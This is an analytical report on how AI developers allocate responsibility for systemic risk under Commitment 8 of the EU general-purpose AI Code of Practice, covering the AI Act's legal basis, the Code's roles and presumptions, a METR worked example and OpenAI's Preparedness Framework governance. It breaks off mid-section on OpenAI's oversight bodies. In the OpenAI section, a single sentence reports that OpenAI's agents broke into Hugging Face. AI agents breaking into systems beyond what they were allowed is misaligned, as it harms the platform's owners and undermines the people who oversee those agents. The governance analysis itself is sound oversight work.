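# How AI developers have assigned responsibility for systemic risk under the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

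## What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require, and who signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. Most of the Code concerns testing, documentation and security. Commitment 8 covers who within a company oversees, manages and monitors the risk that its most capable models could cause large-scale harm, and who checks that this arrangement works.

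OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) signed the whole Code. xAI (Grok) signed only the chapter that contains Commitment 8, and Meta did not sign.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the law behind the Code. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. All five companies are American, but the Act can still apply to them. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether it is based in the Union or in a third country, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

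### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act distinguishes AI models from the products that companies build on them. A chatbot is an AI system, while the trained model underneath it is covered by a separate chapter of rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. It is, roughly, a model trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human-added labels) that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into their own systems.

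The AI Act defines general-purpose AI models loosely, so the European Commission has added a compute threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

Within this group the Act sets apart a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. There are two ways in, which a law firm summarises in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*:

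- The model has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day. The Act presumes this once the cumulative compute used for training passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for an ordinary general-purpose model.
- The Commission designates the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

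The compute threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model does not present systemic risk despite its size. Compute is a crude stand-in for capability, but a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. Schwab and colleagues note that California's 2025 frontier AI law starts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They place the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below California's threshold based on estimated compute, which leaves open whether either has a model above the EU's.

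### The four duties, and what they leave out

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also notify the Commission, and they cannot use the exemption from the documentation duties that the Act gives to free and open-source models.

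Article 55(1) then adds four duties for that class alone, which a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets beside the general ones. A provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
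3. keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

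Article 55 places all four duties on the provider as a company. It does not mention boards, executives, auditors or any internal division of labour, and its list of duties does not use the words "responsibility" or "accountability".

The Code cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 of the AI Act as the legal basis of Commitment 8. Recitals, the numbered explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, help courts and regulators interpret the articles but create no duties on their own. Recital 114 elaborates on the second duty in Article 55(1), assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and gives accountability and governance processes as an example of the risk-management policies that a provider might adopt. Commitment 8 turns this example into a detailed scheme of roles.

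Commitment 8 has an indirect legal basis in the AI Act. Under the plain text of Article 55, a provider would not be in breach merely because it never wrote down who is responsible for its systemic risk. The AI Office would have to argue that, without any such assignment, the provider had failed to assess and mitigate its risks properly. That argument seems plausible against a company with thousands of employees, but harder to win against one that has assigned responsibility in a way the Code does not describe.

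### The Code's three chapters

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has three separately authored chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and cover their duties under Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter, which lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as working group chairs, covers duties under Article 55 and is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models are classed as posing systemic risk.

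The first two chapters are short. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form for each model, with details such as its architecture, training data and energy use, and keep it for at least ten years. The Copyright chapter includes rules on how signatories' web crawlers treat sites whose owners have reserved their rights.

The Safety and Security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes measure by measure. They follow the order in which a company would do the work. The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk (Commitment 1). It identifies and analyses a model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable (2 to 4), and puts safety and security measures in place (5 and 6). It then sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's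 risks and safeguards (7). Commitments 9 and 10 cover serious incidents and record-keeping.

Commitment 8 concerns the people who carry out all the other steps. Commitment 1 requires the Framework to set out who is responsible for what, so a signatory must assign these responsibilities by the time it confirms its Framework. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It must then review the Framework at least once a year.

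The AI Office, but not the public, is entitled to the full, unredacted Framework within five business days of its confirmation. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so a company could give the AI Office a complete allocation of responsibility and show the public little of it.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission announced the first signatories. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha among them. Companies with a model already on the market had to sign before that date, but others could join later.

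As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The first announcement listed 26. The Commission does not explain the difference beyond a general note that some signatories may not appear immediately.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies Commitment 8 affects, because the Safety and Security chapter has practical effect only for signatories with a model in the systemic-risk class. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms, such as Pleias, Dweve and Open Hippo.

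xAI appears in a separate note under the list. Because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way, by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". On Commitment 8, though, xAI has accepted the same text as OpenAI or Google.

Meta did not sign the Code, as it had announced in advance, but it has the same duties under the Act as the companies that did.

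Google signed the Code despite reservations. Kroet quotes Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, who wrote the same week that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI".

### What a signature is worth in law

Commentators disagree about what a company gains legally by signing. Some write that the Code gives signatories a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the regulator must treat them as compliant until it can show otherwise. Others reply that only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations draw up at the Commission's request, have that effect.

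The text of the Act supports the second view. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk with the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, has the relevant rule in paragraph 4. It provides for three cases:

- Providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance", until a harmonised standard is published.
- Compliance with a European harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", as far as the standard covers the duty in question.
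- Providers who use neither must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

Article 55(2) repeats this scheme for the four systemic-risk duties. The word "presumption" occurs only in the sentence about standards. If legislators had meant both routes to have the same effect, they would probably have used it in the preceding sentence too. The Code of Practice takes the same view in its opening objectives, which describe it as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance and recognise that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

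If any doubt remained, the EU legislature removed it in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in many places. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital cannot override an article, but this one agrees with the articles it explains. (It does contain an apparent slip. It gives Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, where the drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about the authorised representatives of providers from outside the EU.)

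The Omnibus also changed how a code gains official standing. The new Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal instrument. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board (made up of member state representatives), and publishes its assessment.

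The removal of the approval procedure makes little practical difference to the existing Code, because the Commission and the Board had already confirmed that it is an adequate voluntary tool. However, Article 53(4) still refers to "an approved code of practice". The sensible reading, given in Recital 41, is that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

A signatory can make its case for compliance by showing that it did what the Code describes, because the Commission has already found the Code adequate. Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But the AI Office can still find that a signatory has breached Article 55, and a company that signed Commitment 8 but assigned responsibility only on paper would have a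 weak defence.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry more about the opposite problem, that relying on codes and standards gives providers so much discretion that it weakens the constraints. They write about AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, but the concern also applies to Commitment 8, where much depends on how a company chooses to describe its own structure.

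### When the rules apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, with powers that include requesting information, gaining access to models and imposing fines.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, from SCL, a British society for technology law, therefore gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

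The Omnibus did not change these dates. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. Schwab and colleagues report the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that the Act has faltered, with its implementation repeatedly delayed. That is a fair description of the high-risk rules, but the timetable for general-purpose models has not changed.

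The transition rule also helps large developers less than it might appear to, because it covers only individual older models. Once a provider has placed one new model with systemic risk on the EU market, it needs to decide who is responsible for that model's risks. It would be strange to assign responsibility differently for the older models, since the company has only one board and one set of executives.

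## How Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers Commitment 8 in less than three pages. Signatories commit to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk at all levels of the company (Measure 8.1), give the people who hold them appropriate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Measure 8.1 is the longest and raises most of the problems of interpretation.

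### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities:

1. Systemic risk oversight: overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk.
2. Systemic risk ownership: managing the risks themselves, which includes running the assessment and mitigation processes and managing the response to serious incidents.
3. Systemic risk support and monitoring: helping with those processes and checking on them.
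4. Systemic risk assurance: telling the overseers whether the processes are adequate.

Banks and insurers commonly divide risk work in a similar way, called the "three lines of defence". The people who run the business manage the risks they create, a separate risk function supports and checks them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. The reasoning is that someone responsible for releasing a product should not be the only judge of whether it is safe.

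Under Commitment 9, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that waits until after an incident to decide who is in charge could easily miss these deadlines.

The signatory then allocates the four responsibilities across five levels of the organisation:

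- the management body in its supervisory function (in practice the board), or "another suitable independent body";
- the management body in its executive function, meaning the senior executives;
- the relevant operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, if available;
- external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors, if available.

A signatory spreads the four responsibilities over the levels of its organisation "as suitable" for its governance structure and organisational complexity, but it cannot leave one out. Measure 8.1 introduces the four with "This includes", and the Code's glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variations as introducing a minimum set, so a company can also add a fifth.

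The definition of the management body fits the five companies less well. The glossary describes it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, which sets strategy, runs the company day to day and supervises executive decisions. One body can hold both the executive and supervisory functions, as on many American boards, where the chief executive is also a director. But Measure 8.1's examples of executive members include a Head of Research and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and in most American companies neither would belong to a legally recognised organ. The examples make sense only if the term covers senior executives generally.

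### The arrangement that counts as enough

The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. Measure 8.1 leaves room for existing arrangements, because its general text does not prescribe a structure. For companies that want more certainty, it also describes one arrangement under which the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled". Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that providers should clearly understand how to meet each measure, and the presumption serves that aim.

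A signatory must meet all four conditions. The Code has lighter versions of three of them for small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are far too large to qualify.

| Responsibility | Who must hold it for the presumption to apply | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member may have the main responsibility |
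| Ownership | Suitable senior executives who also run activities that may create systemic risk, such as the Head of Research or Head of Product, and who assign parts of the job to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one senior executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who does not run such activities | At least one senior executive, with no requirement of separation |
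| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a Chief Audit Executive, with the support of internal audit or an equivalent, and of external assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

A company does not meet the first of these conditions if its full board oversees systemic risk without a committee for it. It does not meet the second if the owner of systemic risk is a head of safety with no authority over research or products. The Code assigns ownership to the executives whose work creates the risk, presumably because they can change that work.

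The condition includes "conducting risk assessments" among the monitoring executive's tasks, so the person who checks the company's risk processes also carries out part of them. The fourth responsibility matters partly because the auditor may be the only person inside the company who can judge the assessments without having worked on them.

Commitment 8 does not give any of the four roles a veto over releases, though a company can choose to give one to the monitoring executive or the board committee. Under Commitment 4, a signatory goes ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the Code does not specify who in the company decides this. Ownership includes managing the risk assessment process, so the natural reading is that the owners decide. On that reading, a Head of Product could decide that his own product is safe enough, over the objections of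 the Chief Risk Officer, and the company would still meet all four conditions.

Meeting the four conditions establishes at most that a signatory has complied with Measure 8.1, so a company with an exemplary committee structure could still fall short on resources or risk culture. This presumption is also different from the AI Act's presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot give.

Each condition requires that the company "has assigned" the responsibility. A risk committee that never meets would satisfy the literal wording, but probably not the purposive interpretation that recital (i) of the chapter calls for, which focuses on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore reasonably allow evidence to overturn the presumption.

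### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks and include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. All four kinds are compulsory under the glossary's definition of "including".

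Computing power matters because testing a model thoroughly means running it many times, on the same kind of chips that the company uses to train its next model and serve its customers. A monitoring executive who has to ask the research department for computing time depends on the people whose work he is supposed to check. Access to information matters most for the overseers, because a board committee that receives the test results after the launch cannot do much with them.

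Measure 8.2 sets no amounts, shares or ratios for resources, and the board must oversee their allocation but need not decide it. An outsider would therefore find it hard to establish a breach unless a risk team plainly lacked the staff or access to do its job.

Measure 8.3 has two parts. Signatories promote a healthy risk culture, and they take appropriate measures to ensure that the people who hold risk responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The Code then gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy culture:

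- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework clearly to staff;
- staff can communicate openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them;
- incentives and sufficient independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework;
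- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

Because these are examples joined by "and/or", a signatory does not have to meet any particular one of them. Non-retaliation, the last item, was a separate commitment (II.13) in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities information about systemic risks. They would also have promised to tell workers once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

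The final wording is broader in some ways. It protects "any person" with information from work for the company, which would include contractors, and it lists forms of retaliation such as demotion, legal action and negative evaluations. But it is weaker because the protection is only one of seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture, whereas the draft made its narrower protection a commitment. A signatory that punished a whistleblower could still argue that its risk culture was healthy on the other six indicators. I would not expect the AI Office to accept that argument, but the company could not have made it under the draft.

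The law partly closes the gap. Recital (d) of the chapter specifies that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower protection law, in conjunction with Article 87 of the AI Act. It is much less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco, for whom the Code's own promise would have mattered most.

### Where the allocation is written down, and who sees it

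A signatory records its allocation of responsibility in several documents, with different readers.

| Document | What it contains about responsibility | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company allocates responsibility, and how it approves updates to the Framework | The full text, unredacted | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
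| Model Report | How the company decided to go ahead with the model | The full text, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary, on the same condition |
| Internal records | Processes, measures and key decisions in managing systemic risk | Whatever it requests | Nothing |

A signatory's Framework describes how responsibility for systemic risk should be divided, and Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to keep it up to date. A signatory that abolishes its Chief Risk Officer post, or moves risk monitoring under the head of research, would therefore have to update its Framework, with a version number, a date and a changelog explaining the reason, and give the new version to the AI Office.

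The yearly review of the Framework must also cover any times the company did not follow it, and why. If the risk committee skipped its reviews, the company should say so there.

The Model Report gives only a partial view of whether responsibility worked that way for a particular model. Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced the decision. It does not require the company to say who made the decision, so a company could describe its process at length without mentioning the Chief Risk Officer's view. The company must provide the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send, without delay, an interim version that includes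 the description of the decision.

Under Measure 10.1, the company keeps track of its processes and key decisions and compiles them if the AI Office asks, but it does not have to keep this information in one place. The ten-year retention period appears after a separate list of technical documents, such as those on the model's architecture and evaluations, and it is unclear whether the period also covers the record of decisions. The AI Office also has legal powers to demand information, which it first used in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

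The public gets the least information about how a company allocates responsibility. Measure 10.2 requires the published summary of a Model Report to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security mitigations. It sets no minimum content for the summary of a Framework, so a company can leave out its allocation of responsibility entirely. The company may also remove sensitive commercial information. Companies therefore publish details of their risk committees and responsible executives largely by choice, or because some other law requires it. If a company publishes nothing about these roles, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't assigned them.

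### How to interpret the wording

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the EU's Publications Office on 28 October 2026, examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. DG CNECT, which includes the AI Office, is the Commission department for digital policy. According to its abstract, the study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is greatest there.

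The study uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words (literal), the surrounding text and related law (systematic), and the purpose of the provision (teleological). It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has practical effect), and notes how the three measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries. It uses this analysis to derive implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

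The abstract describes a legal analysis with practical recommendations but does not present them as the Commission's official position. This matters because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter together with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. Still, a signatory whose structure matches a checklist from the AI Office's own department has a good argument that the structure is adequate.

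The abstract does not go into individual cases, but the same methods can be applied directly to some practical questions about the wording.

A company probably does not have to name a person. Every example in Measure 8.1 is a job title or a type of body, and Measure 1.1 requires a description of how responsibility is allocated. Naming a role is enough as long as it identifies whoever holds it. A Framework that gives ownership to "leadership" or "relevant teams" would hardly meet the requirement to define responsibilities clearly, and a vacant post leaves nobody responsible. The AI Office can ask who held a post when a particular model was released. Journalists and researchers can ask too, but the company does not have to answer them.

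The presumption excludes anyone responsible for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, so a chief executive who runs research cannot be the monitoring executive under it. Any chief executive is probably excluded, since the person at the top answers for research and products even without running them from day to day. Outside the presumption, a company that gives one person both roles is not automatically in breach, because the general definition of support and monitoring does not mention separation. But the company would have to persuade the AI Office that a person can usefully monitor their own decisions, which seems very hard to do if the definition is read in light of its purpose.

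A weakness of the separation rule is that it covers what the monitoring executive is responsible for, but not whom that executive reports to. A Chief Risk Officer would meet the condition as written even if they reported to the Head of Research, who also set their bonus. The only protection against this is in Measure 8.3, which lists "sufficient independence" of risk staff as one of the optional indicators.

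It is also unclear how the rule applies to safety research. The rule gives research as an example of an activity that may produce systemic risk. A team that studies how to make models safer would normally fall outside the rule, but if it also trains the company's models, the rule covers the team's head.

The hardest question is whether an internal council is an "independent body". The glossary defines neither "independent body" nor "suitable". It does define "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, but the Code uses that term for outside evaluators, not for councils. Read together, these terms suggest that the body can be part of the company and that the company can pay its members.

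The body takes the place of the board in its supervisory function, which the glossary describes as overseeing and monitoring executive decisions, so it should at least be independent of the executives who make those decisions. A council made up of the heads of research and product would be supervising its own members' decisions. If most members came from outside those departments, I think its independence would depend on whether it could obtain information without the owners' permission and take its concerns to the board. A council whose members the chief executive appoints and can dismiss at will would be a doubtful substitute for a board committee, even if none of them works in research.

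The answer affects two of the four responsibilities, oversight and assurance, because the assurance provider also reports to the board or to this independent body. A company that relies on a weak council for oversight therefore also lacks a suitable recipient for the assurance provider's findings.

The words "as suitable" and "as appropriate" give companies less discretion than they seem to. "Suitable" has its ordinary meaning, and in the general text of Measure 8.1 it refers to the company's structure and complexity, so a company with a flat hierarchy can do without layers of managers. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. The definition does not mention cost or convenience. Under Recital (a), appropriate measures will often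 require at least the state of the art, which the glossary defines to include the forefront of governance as well as of research and technology.

The presumption applies "as appropriate for the systemic risks", and under Recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A company whose model barely falls into the systemic-risk class could therefore argue for a simpler arrangement. A company with one of the most capable models in the world would find it difficult to argue that it doesn't need an independent risk executive, and might have to do more than the four conditions describe.

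A signatory must arrange external assurance only "as appropriate", but the definition of the fourth responsibility does not qualify internal assurance in this way. The words "if available", in the list of levels, allow for a company with no audit department, but someone must still provide internal assurance.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Commitment II.10) tied both responsibilities and resources to a company's organisational complexity, its governance structure and the systemic risks of its models. In the final Code, structure and complexity still affect how a company distributes responsibilities, but resources have to be appropriate for the risks alone. A company can therefore no longer cite a simple structure to justify a small risk team, as it could have under the draft. This is one of the places where the Code became stricter between March and July 2025.

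### A worked example

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of advanced AI models, wrote a template Framework from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the Code. Its section on responsibility follows the order of Commitment 8, with parts on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture, and adds a part on readiness for serious incidents.

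METR says it does not believe that the template is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a company could not comply simply by copying the template.

METR also reads Measure 1.1 more narrowly than the Code's definitions support. The measure requires a Framework to describe, at a high level, the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. METR takes this to cover Commitments 2 to 6, but the glossary's definition of systemic risk mitigations includes governance mitigations, which fall under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. On that definition, a Framework should also describe how the company resources its risk roles and promotes a risk culture, as well as who holds each role. The template covers these topics anyway, so the difference matters mainly to companies that use METR's reading to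 decide what they can leave out.

The template's August 2025 version includes a risk tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want access to the model's advanced hacking capabilities.

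If a developer used the job titles that the Code gives as examples, its Head of Research and Head of Product would own the risk, a Chief Risk Officer would monitor it, a board risk committee would oversee it, and a Chief Audit Executive would provide assurance.

1. The company tests the model during training. METR's November 2025 version suggests doing so at each doubling of effective computing power, among other points. The Chief Risk Officer is responsible for conducting the risk assessment and needs computing time and access to the model to do it.
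2. The model passes the eight-hour threshold. The Head of Research has to make sure that the security is in place, and the Head of Product that the identity checks will work at launch. Both delegate parts of this to their managers.
3. The Chief Risk Officer checks the safeguards and reports that the identity checks are easy to evade. The Head of Product disagrees and wants to launch on time.
4. The company decides, and describes in the Model Report how it did so.
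5. The Chief Audit Executive tells the risk committee whether the process was adequate, for instance whether the tests took place at the promised points and whether anyone dealt with the Chief Risk Officer's objection.
6. Three months after launch, a customer uses the model in a serious cybersecurity breach. The owners manage the response, and the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send its first report.

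The third step reveals a problem that Commitment 8 does not resolve. Competent people hold all four roles, but the company has no rule for disagreements between the owner and the monitor. A good Framework would include one, for example by sending disputes to the risk committee before launch. In this company, the committee instead hears about the objection from the auditor, possibly when customers already have access.

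### Five questions for comparing companies

Five questions based on the text of Commitment 8 can be asked of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI alike. They are also useful for Meta, although it has made no promise under the Code.

1. Who holds each of the four responsibilities, and is the holder publicly known? The Code accepts a role in place of a name and does not require the company to publish either.
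2. At what level of the company does each holder sit? A board committee, a senior executive and a team lead have very different powers, even if their job descriptions are similar.
3. Is monitoring separate from research and products? This includes the reporting line, which the presumption ignores.
4. What is public? A company may publish its full Framework, a summary that leaves out responsibility, or policies that it wrote for other purposes.
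5. Is there evidence that the allocation worked in a real decision? A delayed release, a restriction that the monitoring executive asked for, or the response to a serious incident would count. An organisation chart would not.

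## OpenAI: responsibility under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two documents about who is responsible for systemic risk. The *Preparedness Framework* explains how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and who decides what to do about the results. It dates from 2023, and the latest confirmed version is version 2 of 15 April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. It also serves as the framework that California's frontier AI law requires.

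OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework. The newer document has only one short section on responsibility, which refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that appendix three months before the final Code came out, and it does not use the Code's four responsibilities.

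The two documents also cover different risks. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that speed up AI research. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. Appendix B asks OpenAI's advisers to assess only the first three areas, so it is unclear who assesses manipulation. The newer document partly fills this gap, because in it OpenAI promises to record why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, drawing on the same advisers' recommendations.

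OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. The statement explains how the company's practices fit the Code. It names both frameworks as current and lists what they cover: risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting, security, incident response, outside expertise and updates. The list closely follows the chapters of the Frontier Governance Framework but omits the one on allocating responsibility. The statement identifies no responsible person or body. It also does not mention that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that month.

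### How a decision travels

Appendix B and the main text of the Preparedness Framework describe a chain with five steps:

1. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" that it opens a new one without precedent. The group can also ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.
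3. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
4. "OpenAI Leadership", which the appendix defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
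5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

As the appendix is worded, the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board, not its committee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says the committee has that power in its comparison of company frameworks with the Code. The difference matters if the committee objects to a release and the rest of the board doesn't. The appendix also doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the committee, so a reversal could come after customers have the model.

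The advisory group mostly advises, and the chief executive can reject its advice on a release. However, it makes the final decision on two matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, which gives it some power to widen or narrow the scope of the rules.

Other provisions limit the group's influence. The chief executive can decide without its participation, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster". The group must also try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is an odd instruction for people who are supposed to challenge a launch, though it may only mean that safeguards should be proportionate.

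### Who sits on each body

The chief executive, Sam Altman, is the only person whose role in the chain is clear from his title. Neither framework identifies anyone he has designated to decide in his place.

Altman or his designee also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The chair position is supposed to rotate. Neither framework lists the members.

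OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, its first leaders were Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. The Frontier Governance Framework places it on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that heads the company's structure, but does not list its current members.

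The Code adds a fourth body to this structure, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. These directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. The document does not name them, though Irish companies must file their directors' names in a public register.

### The four responsibilities

| Responsibility | Who appears to hold it | Level | Does it fit the Code's presumption? |
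|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes, and the Safety and Security Committee for decisions under the Preparedness Framework | Board | The committee does, but the Irish board is doubtful |
| Ownership | The chief executive or a designee | Top executive | Probably |
| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group | Leaders whom the chief executive appoints | Not on the published information |
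| Assurance | No single role | Legal staff and outside firms | No |

#### Oversight

The Frontier Governance Framework gives oversight for EU purposes to the whole board of the Irish company. The Safety and Security Committee is the kind of board committee described in the Code's presumption, but its only role stated in the framework is to receive material updates to that document.

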